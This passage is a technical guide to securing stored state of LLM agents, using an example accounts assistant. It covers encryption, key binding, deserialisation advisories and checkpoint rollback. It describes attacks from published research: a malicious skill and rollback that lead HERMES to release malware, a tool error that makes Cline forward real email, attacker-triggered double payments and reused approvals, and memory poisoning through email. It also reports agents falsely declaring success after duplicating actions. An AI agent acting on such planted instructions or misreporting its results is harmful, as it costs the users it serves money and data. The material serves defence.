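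$$c = p \oplus k, \qquad c \oplus k = p.$$

Suppose a checkpoint contains a payment of £1,000. Computers usually store the digit 1 as the byte 00110001 and the digit 9 as 00111001, which differ in a single bit. An attacker who knows where the amount is can flip that bit in the encrypted record without having the key, and the record then decrypts to £9,000. *Symmetric encryption*, a page from the documentation of a Python cryptography library, warns that a lack of authentication can often compromise secrecy too. It recommends adding a *message authentication code*, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can calculate. An ordinary checksum wouldn't help, because the attacker could recalculate it after editing the record.

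| Attacker | Disk encryption | Application encryption alone | Application encryption with an integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who steals a drive | Can't read it | Can't read it | Can't read it |
| Contractor who copies an exported database backup | Can usually read it | Can't read encrypted fields | Can't read encrypted fields |
| Thief with the database password | Can read and change records | Can't read encrypted fields, but may be able to change them unnoticed | Can't read encrypted fields or edit them unnoticed |
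| Someone who controls the running assistant | Can read and change records | Can read and change records | Can read and change records |
| Supplier who plants text in an invoice | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

A thief who can write to the database can still delete records or overwrite them with junk data. The integrity check raises an error when a record has been changed, so the change doesn't go unnoticed, but the assistant still loses Ana's draft unless someone has kept a good copy.

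### Authenticated encryption, step by step

*Authenticated encryption* hides a record and detects changes to it in one operation. A common choice is AES, the standard block cipher, in a mode called GCM. The software supplies four inputs:

1. The *key* is a secret of 16, 24 or 32 bytes.
2. The *nonce* is a number that the software uses only once with that key. It is usually 12 bytes long and doesn't have to be secret.
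3. The *plaintext* is the material to hide, such as the bytes of Ana's checkpoint.
4. The *associated data* consists of facts that stay readable, such as the thread identifier. The cipher doesn't encrypt them, but they affect the result.

The cipher returns a *ciphertext*, which is as long as the plaintext, and a 16-byte *tag*. With $K$ for the key, $N$ for the nonce, $P$ for the plaintext, $A$ for the associated data, $C$ for the ciphertext and $T$ for the tag,

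$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(N, P, A), \qquad \mathrm{Dec}_K(N, C, A, T) \in \{P, \bot\}.$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that decryption fails and returns no plaintext. Decryption fails if anyone has changed the ciphertext or the tag, or if the software supplies the wrong key, nonce or associated data. The flipped bit in the £1,000 payment would therefore produce an error. For a short record, a thief who guesses a tag has roughly a one in $2^{128}$ chance of guessing correctly.

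The error doesn't show which input was wrong. An attack, a disk fault and a configuration mistake all produce the same failure, so an operator has to investigate to tell them apart.

Reusing a nonce breaks the protection. If the software encrypts two records with the same key and nonce in GCM mode, the secret bytes cancel out:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2.$$

Reusing a nonce with the same key is worse for checkpoints than for most data, because consecutive checkpoints of a thread are often nearly identical. XORing two such ciphertexts gives zero wherever the original texts match, so a thief can see exactly which parts changed. If he already knows one of the two texts, he can work out the other. Repeated nonces can also let him forge valid authentication tags.

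### A row copied from one client to another

Suppose the accounts assistant encrypts every checkpoint with a single key and uses no associated data. The thief can't read North's checkpoints, but he can still write to the database. He copies the nonce, ciphertext and tag from Ana's latest checkpoint over those in Ben's. When Ben asks the assistant to carry on, the software decrypts the row with the right key. The tag is valid because the encrypted record has been moved but not changed, so Ben's session opens with North's invoices and bank credential.

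The operator can prevent this by binding each record to its place. When the software encrypts Ana's checkpoint, it includes these identifiers as associated data:

$$A = (\text{tenant: North},\ \text{thread: 17},\ \text{checkpoint: 42}).$$

When Ben resumes his own thread, the software builds the associated data from his login and the checkpoint he is entitled to load:

$$A' = (\text{tenant: South},\ \text{thread: 9},\ \text{checkpoint: 8}).$$

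Decryption fails because $A' \neq A$. But if the software reads the tenant from the copied row, the thief can copy that field too, and $A'$ will match $A$.

The identifiers also need an unambiguous format. If the software simply joins them, tenant "north1" with thread "7" gives the same text as tenant "north" with thread "17". Labelled fields or fixed lengths avoid this.

Separate keys for each tenant solve part of the same problem. If the software chooses the key based on Ben's login, it tries to decrypt North's record with South's key and fails. But all of North's threads share a key, so the thief could still put a payroll manager's checkpoint into Ana's thread.

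| Row the thief puts back | One key, nothing bound | One key per tenant, chosen from the login | One key, with identifiers bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's row in South's thread | Loads | Fails | Fails |
| A row from one North thread in another | Loads | Loads | Fails |
| An older row from the same thread, under its own identifier | Loads | Loads | Loads |

The older row loads in every case, because only a separate check of freshness can detect it.

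Per-tenant keys have other advantages. A leaked key exposes only one client's records. If South leaves, the operator can destroy South's key, which makes its data unreadable even in old backups. Operators should use per-tenant keys and bind the identifiers if they can manage both.

### LangGraph's built-in encryption

Agent Server, LangChain's server for running agents, can encrypt stored data in two ways. According to LangChain's *Add encryption at rest*, the simpler one needs a single AES key, which the operator puts in an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts). The server then encrypts checkpoint contents automatically. LangChain recommends this option for most deployments.

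By default, setting the key encrypts checkpoints but not the other data that Agent Server stores as JSON, a text format made of named fields. LangChain leaves those fields readable unless the operator lists them by name. A listed field is encrypted wherever it occurs in threads, runs, scheduled jobs and long-term memory. An operator who only sets the key therefore leaves the assistant's memories in plain text. A thread's current values are also stored as JSON, so the operator should check whether parts of the conversation are readable there.

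Some fields, including the user's identifier and permissions, have to stay readable even if the operator lists them for encryption. A thief could still learn who uses the assistant and what they are allowed to do. The server also can't search or filter by encrypted fields.

LangChain's documentation specifies AES but not its mode, which determines whether the server can detect changes. The option uses PyCryptodome, a Python encryption library. PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* describes authenticated modes that also accept a header as associated data. An operator can test a deployment by changing one byte of an encrypted checkpoint on a test server and trying to resume the thread. Another useful test is to replace a record with an unencrypted one. Software that accepts both kinds makes encryption easier to switch on, but it also lets an attacker bypass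 the encryption by writing an unencrypted record.

The open-source LangGraph library lets developers plug in a cipher through a standard interface. According to LangChain's *encrypt*, the cipher receives only the plaintext, with no argument for associated data, and returns its own name and the ciphertext. A cipher that uses only this interface can't bind a record to its thread, so if both threads share a key, North's checkpoint would also decrypt in South's thread. A developer who wants the binding has to pass the identifiers to the cipher some other way.

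According to LangChain's *Agent Server changelog*, version 0.17 introduced a newer format for the server's AES encryption that adds a version to each encrypted record. This allows *lazy key rotation*, in which the server moves to a new key without converting every record at once. The changelog doesn't mention binding, so an operator with several clients should also try the copied-row attack on a test server.

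### Custom encryption and keys for each tenant

To give each tenant its own key, a developer writes functions that the server calls before storing data and after retrieving it. These functions can choose a key based on the *context* they receive, such as the tenant's name. The caller can send the context in a request header, but a faulty program could then name the wrong tenant. LangChain's *types* describes a safer method, in which the server derives the context from the verified login.

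Even custom encryption functions leave some data readable, including thread and checkpoint identifiers, the step number, links to parent checkpoints and limits on a run. Field names also stay readable because the database merges updates by name, and according to LangChain's *Encryption*, the server rejects functions that add or remove names. A field name such as "overdraft_warning" reveals some information even when the field's value is encrypted.

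LangChain provides sample code that encrypts JSON values with Fernet, a scheme that combines encryption with an integrity check. The sample marks each encrypted value with the prefix "encrypted:". When reading, it decrypts values with the prefix and returns all others unchanged. LangChain recommends this so that developers can encrypt more fields later without converting old records. But an attacker who can modify the stored data can replace an encrypted value with a plain one, and the software will accept it. The sample therefore keeps these fields secret but doesn't protect them against changes. Once an operator has converted the old records, the code should reject any unmarked value in a field that ought to be encrypted.

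The sample doesn't bind a value to its field either. If North's records had encrypted fields for who prepared a payment and who approved it, the thief could swap the two values and both would decrypt. A developer could fix this using the record type and field name in LangChain's *EncryptionContext*. It has no separate entry for the thread or checkpoint, so the developer would have to add those.

The protection from per-tenant keys also depends on how the software selects the key when it reads a record. The server stores the context in plain text beside the encrypted data and restores it automatically for decryption. If the thief copies North's ciphertext into South's thread but leaves South's context in place, decryption fails. But if he also copies North's context, the software uses North's key and decrypts the record. The software should therefore compare the tenant in the restored context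 with the logged-in user's tenant.

### Envelope encryption and key rotation

Calling a key management service for every field would be slow. *Envelope encryption* avoids this with two layers of keys:

1. The software asks the service for a new *data key*, which it receives in plain and encrypted form.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint itself with the plain data key.
3. It stores the encrypted data key with the checkpoint and eventually discards the plain one.
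4. To read the checkpoint later, it asks the service to decrypt the data key.

The *master key* that encrypts the data keys never leaves the service, and the service never receives the checkpoint. A thief who copies the database gets the encrypted data keys but can't use them. LangChain's sample for Amazon's cloud reuses a data key for up to five minutes or 100 messages.

HashiCorp, which sells a key management product called Vault, describes a similar system at its customer Ariso. Ariso wanted separate keys for each organisation, user and session. To avoid managing tens of thousands of keys, it derives them from a single key. A row copied between two of Ana's own sessions should then fail to decrypt, as long as the software derives the key from the session making the request.

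The Amazon sample binds the tenant's name as associated data, and LangChain presents this as tenant isolation. However, the encrypted record also contains a copy of the name, and the sample's decryption function uses that copy without comparing it with the tenant making the request. All tenants also share one master key. If the thief moves North's record into South's thread, the name in the record still matches the tag, so the record decrypts. The binding only detects changes to the name. Amazon's library returns the name along with the plaintext, but the sample discards it. Comparing it with the logged-in tenant would take a few lines of code.

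Envelope encryption makes it easy to replace the master key regularly. The service keeps the old versions to decrypt existing data keys and uses the new version to encrypt new ones, so the checkpoints don't need to be encrypted again. But an attacker who already has an unencrypted data key can still read every record that uses it.

To move an old record to a new key, a custom function can return LangChain's *DecryptResult*, which contains the plaintext and a replacement ciphertext. The server can then update records as people use them. Threads that nobody opens keep their old encryption, so the operator has to convert them before destroying the old key.

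Changing the encryption software is riskier. Agent Server versions 0.5.34 to 0.6.21 included an early form of custom encryption, and LangChain warns that upgrading corrupts the data encrypted with it. An operator should test that old checkpoints still open before upgrading the live system.

### How loading a checkpoint can run code

A running agent's state consists of Python objects, such as messages and dates. *Serialisation* converts these objects into bytes so they can be saved, and *deserialisation* turns the bytes back into objects. For some objects, the saved bytes contain the name of the object's type and the values needed to rebuild it. When the software loads such an object, it looks up the type in Python and runs the code that creates the object.

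An attacker who can write those bytes may be able to name harmful code in them instead of a message or a date. That code then runs during loading, before the agent takes a step or calls the model. Four LangGraph security advisories concern this problem.

| Advisory | What the software loads | Access the attacker needs | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | Checkpoints saved in JSON mode | A way to make the application save a payload in that mode | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
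| CVE-2026-27794 | Cached results of steps | Write access to the cache | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Checkpoints in the msgpack format | Write access to the checkpoint store | langgraph 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-48775 | Checkpoints containing JSON | Write access to the checkpoint store | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-64439 without the usual break-in. LangGraph normally saved checkpoints in msgpack, a compact data format. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), certain invalid Unicode characters made this fail, and LangGraph then switched to a JSON mode in which loading could run code. Miggo's *CVE-2025-64439* explains that an attacker might exploit this if he could make the application save a payload in that mode. He wouldn't need the database password, because the application would write the payload. The fix, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1527*,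 restricts loading to approved types and phases out saving in JSON mode.

The cache flaw, CVE-2026-27794, involves pickle, a Python format whose data can trigger function calls when loaded. The software could fall back to pickle when msgpack failed. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) notes that caching is off by default, so an application is at risk only if a developer has enabled it for at least one step and an attacker can write to the cache. The fix disables the pickle fallback by default.

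The other two advisories concern an attacker who can already change stored checkpoints. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives the maintainers' view that this access already implies a serious incident in most deployments. The maintainers knew of no attacks and no practical way to carry one out in existing deployments. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) makes the same point about the JSON flaw, and both advisories describe the fixes as an extra layer of defence.

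The maintainers have a good case, since an attacker who can edit checkpoints can already do a lot of harm, but running code would let him do more. GitLab lists environment variables among the things he could then reach, and LangGraph's built-in option keeps its AES key in one. An attacker who started with only write access to the database could therefore obtain the key, read every encrypted checkpoint and forge new ones with valid tags. The maintainers' argument is also weaker for a shared cache. OSV mentions caches that other tenants or services can reach, where an attacker might have write access without breaking in.

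Upgrading doesn't fully fix the msgpack problem. GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* describes a strict mode that only loads approved types, but an operator has to switch it on. LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* explains that otherwise the software logs a warning about an unknown type and loads it anyway. This was still the default in version 4.3.2, and LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026) tells developers of new applications to use strict mode or supply their own list of approved types. For the accounts assistant, the list would contain the few types its developers defined, such as a payment or an invoice.

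### Checking the tag before deserialising

Encryption can block these attacks on the checkpoint store if the software checks the tag on the raw bytes first, and decrypts them and passes them to the deserialiser only if the tag is valid. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag, so their bytes never reach the code that builds objects.

If a developer instead stores a checksum inside the checkpoint, next to the payment list, the software has to deserialise the checkpoint to read the checksum. Deserialising runs the harmful code, so the check might correctly report a change, but only after the code has run.

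The software must also refuse records without a valid tag. If it still accepts unencrypted checkpoints from before the operator switched encryption on, the thief can write an unencrypted one with a harmful payload. According to LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer*, LangGraph's encrypting component converts an object into a type label and bytes, then encrypts the bytes. The software uses the label to determine which format to expect, so a careful design would bind the label as associated data to stop a thief from switching formats.

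Strict mode is still useful with authenticated encryption. It limits what an insider with the key can do, and it helps in cases like CVE-2025-64439, where the application itself saves the attacker's payload and so would encrypt it with the proper key and give it a valid tag. A cache needs its own protection, since encrypting checkpoints doesn't protect cached results stored elsewhere.

### State that a model provider returns in sealed form

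Model providers use similar methods when their customers store part of an agent's state. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it may need them in the next call. OpenAI can return this reasoning as an encrypted item, which the customer's software stores and sends back with the next request. The customer can't read it, and OpenAI doesn't have to keep the conversation on its servers.

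Anthropic attaches a signature to each block of Claude's thinking. When the customer's software sends a block back, for example after a tool call, Anthropic's service uses the signature to check that the block came from Claude. The software has to return blocks unchanged, so a compaction step that shortens or rewrites them can cause an error.

These sealed items protect only a small part of the accounts assistant's checkpoint. The earlier visible replies don't have to come from Claude, so a thief could change one to "Ana has approved the list" without touching the signed thinking, and the signature would still be valid. The operator needs its own tag covering the whole checkpoint, including the messages, the payment list and the next step.

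The same applies if the operator saves space by storing Ana's checkpoint in her browser between visits. Ana could edit the checkpoint or send back an old one, so the server should treat it like any other record that an outsider can access.

### Search indexes and what embeddings reveal

An assistant that searches its memories by meaning usually keeps an *embedding* of each entry, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a model calculates from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When Ana asks about late deliveries, the software calculates an embedding $q$ of her question and compares it with the embedding $m$ of each memory, often with the cosine similarity

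$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}.$$

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the texts are. An ordinary search index needs the numbers unencrypted to compare them, so an operator could encrypt every memory and still leave the index readable.

Embedding a text doesn't encrypt it, although the resulting numbers look meaningless. Researchers have trained models that reconstruct text from its embedding and can recover short passages almost word for word. A memory such as "Acorn gives North 12% off" is short enough that it could be recovered this way.

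A thief can also test guesses about the text without reconstructing it. He can calculate embeddings for "North is behind on its tax" and "North is planning redundancies" with the same model, then check whether any stored embedding is close to either one. Many embedding models are publicly available. This works better for subjects than for exact figures, because two sentences that differ only in an account number may have very similar embeddings.

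An operator should protect the index as carefully as the memories. One option is to encrypt it on disk and decrypt it only in the search program's memory. *Module checkpoint* on docs.rs describes a Rust vector-search library that can save its index unencrypted or encrypted with AES-GCM. The encrypted file starts with 16 readable bytes, which include a version, a key number and a counter. The library authenticates these bytes as associated data, so decryption fails if someone replaces them with another file's. It also builds the nonce from the counter, so the counter must never repeat under the same key, even after someone restores a backup.

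Encrypting the file protects the numbers in it if someone steals the file, but not if an attacker controls the search program, because the program holds the numbers unencrypted while it runs.

If anyone can edit the readable index, the thief can change which memories the search finds by altering their embeddings, even if he can't change the encrypted memories themselves. He could give an old, harmless note the embedding of a question about payments, so that it keeps appearing in Ana's payment runs, or move a fraud warning's embedding so far from any likely question that the search never finds it. Every memory would still pass its integrity check. To prevent this, the software can protect the embedding with the same tag as the text and check both before using a result.

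### False records with valid tags

An authentication tag can reveal changes made to data between encryption and decryption, but not errors introduced before encryption. LangChain fixed a fault in Agent Server's AES encryption of JSON data that lost the format and precision of some numbers, such as by storing 4.0 as 4. If the software altered the numbers before encrypting them, an integrity check wouldn't have caught the fault, because the tag would have matched the altered data.

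The same is true of a poisoned memory. If an email leads the assistant to save a false account number for Acorn, the software encrypts that number with North's key and binds it to North. When Ana prepares the December payments, the tag is valid, so the false number loads unchanged. The tag also protects the entry's "outside" tier from tampering by the thief, so the payment tool can still use that tier to refuse the number.

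## Restoring a genuine but outdated checkpoint

If the accounts assistant resumes from a checkpoint saved between Ana's approval and the payments, it can pay North's suppliers twice. The thief with the database password can cause this by deleting a newer checkpoint, without putting an old copy back. Suppose checkpoint 42 of Ana's thread was saved on Tuesday just before the payments, and checkpoint 43 just after them. If he deletes checkpoint 43, the software resumes from checkpoint 42, which has a valid tag and matching identifiers.

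A checkpoint is fresh if it is the last one the software saved for its thread. A valid tag can't show this, because saving a newer checkpoint doesn't change the older one. Including the checkpoint number in the associated data stops the thief from passing off number 42 as number 43. But the software can't reject number 42 under its own number unless it knows that number 43 existed, and the thief has deleted the only evidence of that.

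Restoring an old checkpoint can also do harm when nobody has tampered with anything. A support engineer who rewinds Ana's thread to fix a fault already knows that the checkpoint is old, so a freshness check doesn't help him. The danger is that the restore returns the assistant's state to Tuesday but doesn't undo later payments, emails or changes to files outside the checkpoint.

### Hash chains and a record outside the database

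A *hash* is a short fingerprint of some data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each record includes the hash of the record before it. If $c_n$ is the content of record $n$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data, then

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, c_n).$$

If the thief edits or removes checkpoint 41, the hash inside checkpoint 42 no longer matches the checkpoint before it. The tag has to cover that hash, or the thief could recalculate all the later hashes. The pointer in each LangGraph snapshot doesn't create such a chain, because it identifies the previous snapshot but doesn't depend on its contents.

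A chain shows when a checkpoint is missing from the middle, but not when the latest ones are missing. Checkpoints 1 to 42 form a complete chain, as they did on Tuesday before number 43 existed. The operator therefore has to record which checkpoint is the latest, somewhere the thief can't change it. The record can be the latest hash or a *monotonic counter*, a number that only goes up. Suppose a separate service with its own password holds the latest hash, $L = h_{43}$. The software accepts a checkpoint only if its hash equals $L$, so it refuses number 42.

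The latest hash identifies a checkpoint more exactly than a counter does. If an engineer rewinds the thread to checkpoint 42 and runs it again, two genuine checkpoints may both have the number 43, and a counter can't distinguish them.

These ideas come from research on trusted hardware. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) protects small programs on computers whose operating system might be hostile. Such a program keeps its encrypted state on an ordinary disk, where an attacker can replace it with an older copy, for example to undo a password change. The only safe place for a record of the latest state is a security chip with very little memory.

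A simple counter can fail after a crash. If the computer raises the counter to 44 and crashes before writing state 44 to disk, no state on the disk will ever match the counter again, and the program permanently stops working. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that the program can't tell such a crash from an attack.

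Parno and colleagues solved this by chaining the requests that the program receives:

1. The software saves the current state and the new request, $r_n$, to disk.
2. The program stores $h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, r_n)$ in the chip and only then carries out the request.
3. After a crash, the software supplies the saved state and request again. If they produce the hash in the chip, the program repeats the request. A different request would produce a different hash, so an attacker can't use a crash to get a second try.

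This works because their programs always respond to the same request in the same way. A language model may reply differently each time, so the accounts assistant would have to save each model reply before acting on it and read the saved reply after a restart. A simpler method is to write checkpoint 44 first and then update the outside hash. A crash between the two leaves checkpoint 43 as the current one, and the assistant repeats one step. However, anyone who can crash the assistant at that moment can make it repeat the step.

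The memory in the security chips that Parno and colleagues studied would also wear out in under 28 hours if a program wrote to it every second. A chip's counter belongs to one machine, so a program can't move to another server and keep its count. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes ROTE, a system Matetic and colleagues introduced in 2017, which instead uses counters that several machines maintain together by agreeing on each value.

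*Fidelius* (2018), a design for protecting secrets in web browsers, notes that home users don't have such a group of machines. In its design, a remote server keeps a revision number that rises with every change to the stored data. The accounts assistant could use the same method by keeping the number in a small table in a second database, which would stop a thief who can write to only one of the two databases.

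Updating the outside record for every change takes time. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) suggests updating it periodically with one hash for the whole store. The thief could then undo anything saved since the last update, so a payment system should update the record at every checkpoint.

A rule that state may only move forward also blocks the engineer's legitimate rollback. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) presents REBOUND, a system that permits authorised rollbacks. A trusted monitor checks whether the person may roll back, records who did it and why, and includes the rollback in the protected history. In Ana's thread, the contents of checkpoint 42 would become a new checkpoint 44, and checkpoint 43 would remain stored.

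The list of versions to choose from needs the same protection. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could show the engineer an outdated list and lead him to restore a version that the operator has withdrawn as unsafe. Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases but not on agents, and found that it added less than a second to simple builds.

### Facts that no longer belong together

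An authorised rewind can still be unsafe. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to remove malware from a project before release. The agent deletes the malicious code, scans the project and records that it passed. Someone then restores the files from before the cleanup, but the agent's record of the scan remains. The agent therefore releases the project as verified, with the malware in it. The restored files and the scan result are both genuine, but the scan was run on the cleaned files.

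The missing property is *execution continuity*. The state, decisions, assumptions and effects that a restored run relies on must all fit a single valid history, one that could have happened without the rewind. Wu and colleagues describe the situation after a restore at time $t_r$ as

$$\hat{X} = \big( (s_i)_{i \in K},\ (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\ W^{t_r} \big).$$

$K$ is the set of components that the checkpoint covers, and $s_i$ is the saved state of component $i$. A component $j$ outside the checkpoint has some other state, $\rho_j$, which may be newer or older. $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world as it is now, including the bank. The three parts can come from three different moments, and this causes five kinds of failure:

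| Failure | What goes wrong | In the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete state | The checkpoint omits something the run needs | The assistant recalls checking the invoices, but the invoice folder has gone back to an unchecked version |
| Inconsistent state | The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | Monday's payment list appears with Tuesday's approval |
| Changed external state | A saved decision no longer fits the outside world | North has removed Acorn's account from its register, but the restored list still treats the account as verified |
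| Replay with different choices | The model or a tool produces a different result, and an earlier check or approval still counts | The assistant drafts a new payment list and uses Ana's approval of the old one |
| Unrecorded external effect | The rewind erases the record of an action but not its effect | The bank has paid Acorn, but the checkpoint lists the payment as pending |

Because the assistant can make different choices after each restore, someone could also keep restoring an old checkpoint until a check passes. For example, if the assistant inspects ten random invoices and finds a false one, a dishonest clerk could keep restoring the earlier checkpoint until the sample misses it.

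### Attacks on HERMES, Cline and LangGraph

Wu and colleagues turned three of these failures into working attacks. None of them required access to the stored checkpoints.

The attack on HERMES exploits a rollback that restores a project's files but doesn't reset its security check result. The attacker supplies a *skill*, a file of instructions for the agent. The skill tells the agent to clean the project, and HERMES saves a copy of the files just before the first change. The agent then runs a real security check, which passes. Next, the skill directs the agent to a file that doesn't exist, which interrupts the release. The skill recommends HERMES's own rollback command for such interruptions. When the user runs that command, the malicious files return but the passing result remains, and the agent releases the files. A recent detector of malicious skills did not flag this one.

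Cline is a coding agent that works inside a code editor. In this attack, it is migrating mailboxes through a mail service that keeps track of which mailbox is active. Cline saves a checkpoint just before adding a forwarding rule to a test mailbox. After adding the rule, it selects the real mailbox for a harmless inspection, and a tool the attacker controls returns an error. The user restores Cline's task history from the checkpoint, so Cline adds the rule again. But the real mailbox is still active in the mail service, so the rule now forwards the user's real email.

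The attack on LangGraph causes a double payment. One step in the workflow submits a payment and then fetches the receipt from a server that the attacker controls. The server waits until the payment has gone through, then returns an error. Because the step didn't finish, LangGraph saves no new checkpoint. It resumes from the old one, which records the payment as approved but not yet made, and pays again. A supplier could do this to the accounts assistant just by hosting the receipts on its own website.

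### How often restored runs fail

To find out how common the failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each of five systems, for 1,735 runs in all. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery function. CrewAI is a framework for teams of agents, and E2B provides isolated cloud computers for agents to work in. The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each failure.

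| System | What the checkpoint covers | Incomplete state | Inconsistent state | Changed external state | Different choices | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages and workflow | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | Messages and workflow | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| HERMES | Project files and the last turn of conversation | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | Project files and task history, restored together or separately | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
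| E2B | The whole cloud computer, including running programs | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| Share of all 1,735 runs | | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

Saving the whole computer eliminated the two failures of internal state, but half the E2B runs still made different choices after the restore. HERMES and Cline save files as well as conversation and don't always restore both to the same moment, a problem that LangGraph and CrewAI avoid.

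The researchers counted a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could alter the task's outcome. This is a broad test, and the percentages don't measure successful attacks. The researchers also used malicious skills to build attacks from 30 of the failures, and all 30 worked. The 2.3% for unrecorded effects would probably be much higher for an accounts assistant, since most of the benchmark tasks involved local files and had no lasting effect elsewhere. The table isn't a ranking, because the systems save checkpoints at different times. CrewAI, for instance, has a zero for changed external state because it saves at the start of a task, before the agent depends on anything outside.

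Some of the failures came from vague wording. The researchers found 1,357 expressions in the agents' state, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning depended on context. If the assistant's checkpoint contains "pay the invoices due now", the assistant will select different invoices on Friday than on Tuesday. Software should save the date and the invoice numbers instead.

If the assistant saved the checkpoint before paying, to avoid paying twice, a crash between the two steps would leave a record of a payment that never happened, and Acorn would get nothing. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows and saving first in 93.

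### Duplicate payments and reused approvals

Many payment services guard against duplicate payments by accepting a request identifier, also called an idempotency key. If a second request has the same identifier, the service returns the first result without paying again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a restored agent can get around this check. The agent creates a random identifier and transfers $500. The recipient controls a confirmation service, which sends back a malformed reply and crashes the agent. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer and the agent creates a new identifier, so the bank accepts a second $500 payment.

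This happened in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The tests used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could be around 70%. But the cause is clear, and any agent that generates a random identifier after the checkpoint is exposed to the same attack.

They also tested whether rewinding an agent could make a used approval work again. An employee asks the agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager grants a single-use approval. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the point where it received the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. In both trials, a server that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

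Two trials can't establish a rate, but the result depends more on the server's code than on chance. Zheng and colleagues also cite a user's report that restoring a snapshot of HashiCorp's Vault brought back a single-use token.

A more careful model would check for the first payment before sending another. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services, where requests timed out or produced errors. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the strongest models usually checked first and repeated the action only 0.5% of the time. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models repeated the action 56% of the time.

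Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent always completes a lost request within time $T$, and an action takes up to $\lambda$ to show up in a search. If the original request takes effect after a delay $\delta > T + \lambda$, then everything the agent sees before time $T$ is the same as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends it again and both take effect.

Waiting prevents duplicates only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of runs. When every service accepted request identifiers, duplicates across the main tests fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original identifier caused a duplicate.

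Li's agents still had the first identifier in their context when they tried again, whereas a rewind removes it, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the 10 out of 10 in the restore experiment. The operator also can't rely on the agent to report duplication, since agents declared success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

### Three remedies for Ana's payment

Suppose the assistant pays Acorn £1,200 for invoice 881, and Acorn's receipt page then fails. The software resumes from checkpoint 42, which was saved after Ana approved the payment but before the assistant made it.

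The operator can have ordinary code create the request identifier during the approval step and save it in checkpoint 42. The payment tool attaches the saved identifier and ignores any that the model supplies. When the assistant tries the payment again, the bank recognises the identifier and returns the result of the first payment. It's safer to build the identifier from the client and invoice number than to choose one at random, because the code will then create the same identifier if the engineer rewinds to checkpoint 41, before the approval. The bank has to support identifiers and keep them for as long as anyone might restore the thread.

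A server outside the agent can instead keep a record of used approvals. Ana's approval names Acorn, the account, the amount and the invoice, and the server marks it as used before sending the payment. A second attempt fails even if the restored assistant still holds the approval. If the server crashes after marking the approval but before paying, Ana has to check with the bank and approve again, which is inconvenient but doesn't cost North £1,200. The operator must not restore this record along with the agent, or the used approval will become valid again.

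Zheng and colleagues propose a rule for what a restored agent may do. Software between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible action. If the restored agent makes the same request again, the software returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. If the agent makes a different request, the software blocks it until someone openly starts a new branch. In their design, a language model decides whether two requests mean the same thing, but it could misjudge them or an attacker could fool it. For payments, ordinary code could compare the account, amount and invoice number instead. Zheng and colleagues haven't built the defence, so nobody knows how well it works.

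| Remedy | Assistant repeats the £1,200 payment | Engineer tries to use Ana's approval to pay someone else | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved request identifier | The bank returns the first result | Doesn't stop him, because a new payment has a new identifier | The bank has to support it |
| Server's record of used approvals | The server refuses | The server refuses | A restored backup can revive approvals |
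| Replay the result or start a new branch | The software returns the logged result | The software blocks him until he starts a branch, which should require a new approval | A crash can leave an action out of the log |

The assistant should use both the saved identifier and the record of approvals, because the identifier doesn't stop a redirected payment and the record doesn't recover a lost receipt. The branch rule is most useful for services that accept no identifier, as is common with email. The software should log each email before sending it. If the log shows an attempt with no result, the email may or may not have gone out, so the software should ask Ana. In Li's tests, the strongest models usually asked a person when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. They duplicated these actions less often than actions they could look up, because a look-up can miss an action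 still in progress.

### Rewinding memory to remove poison

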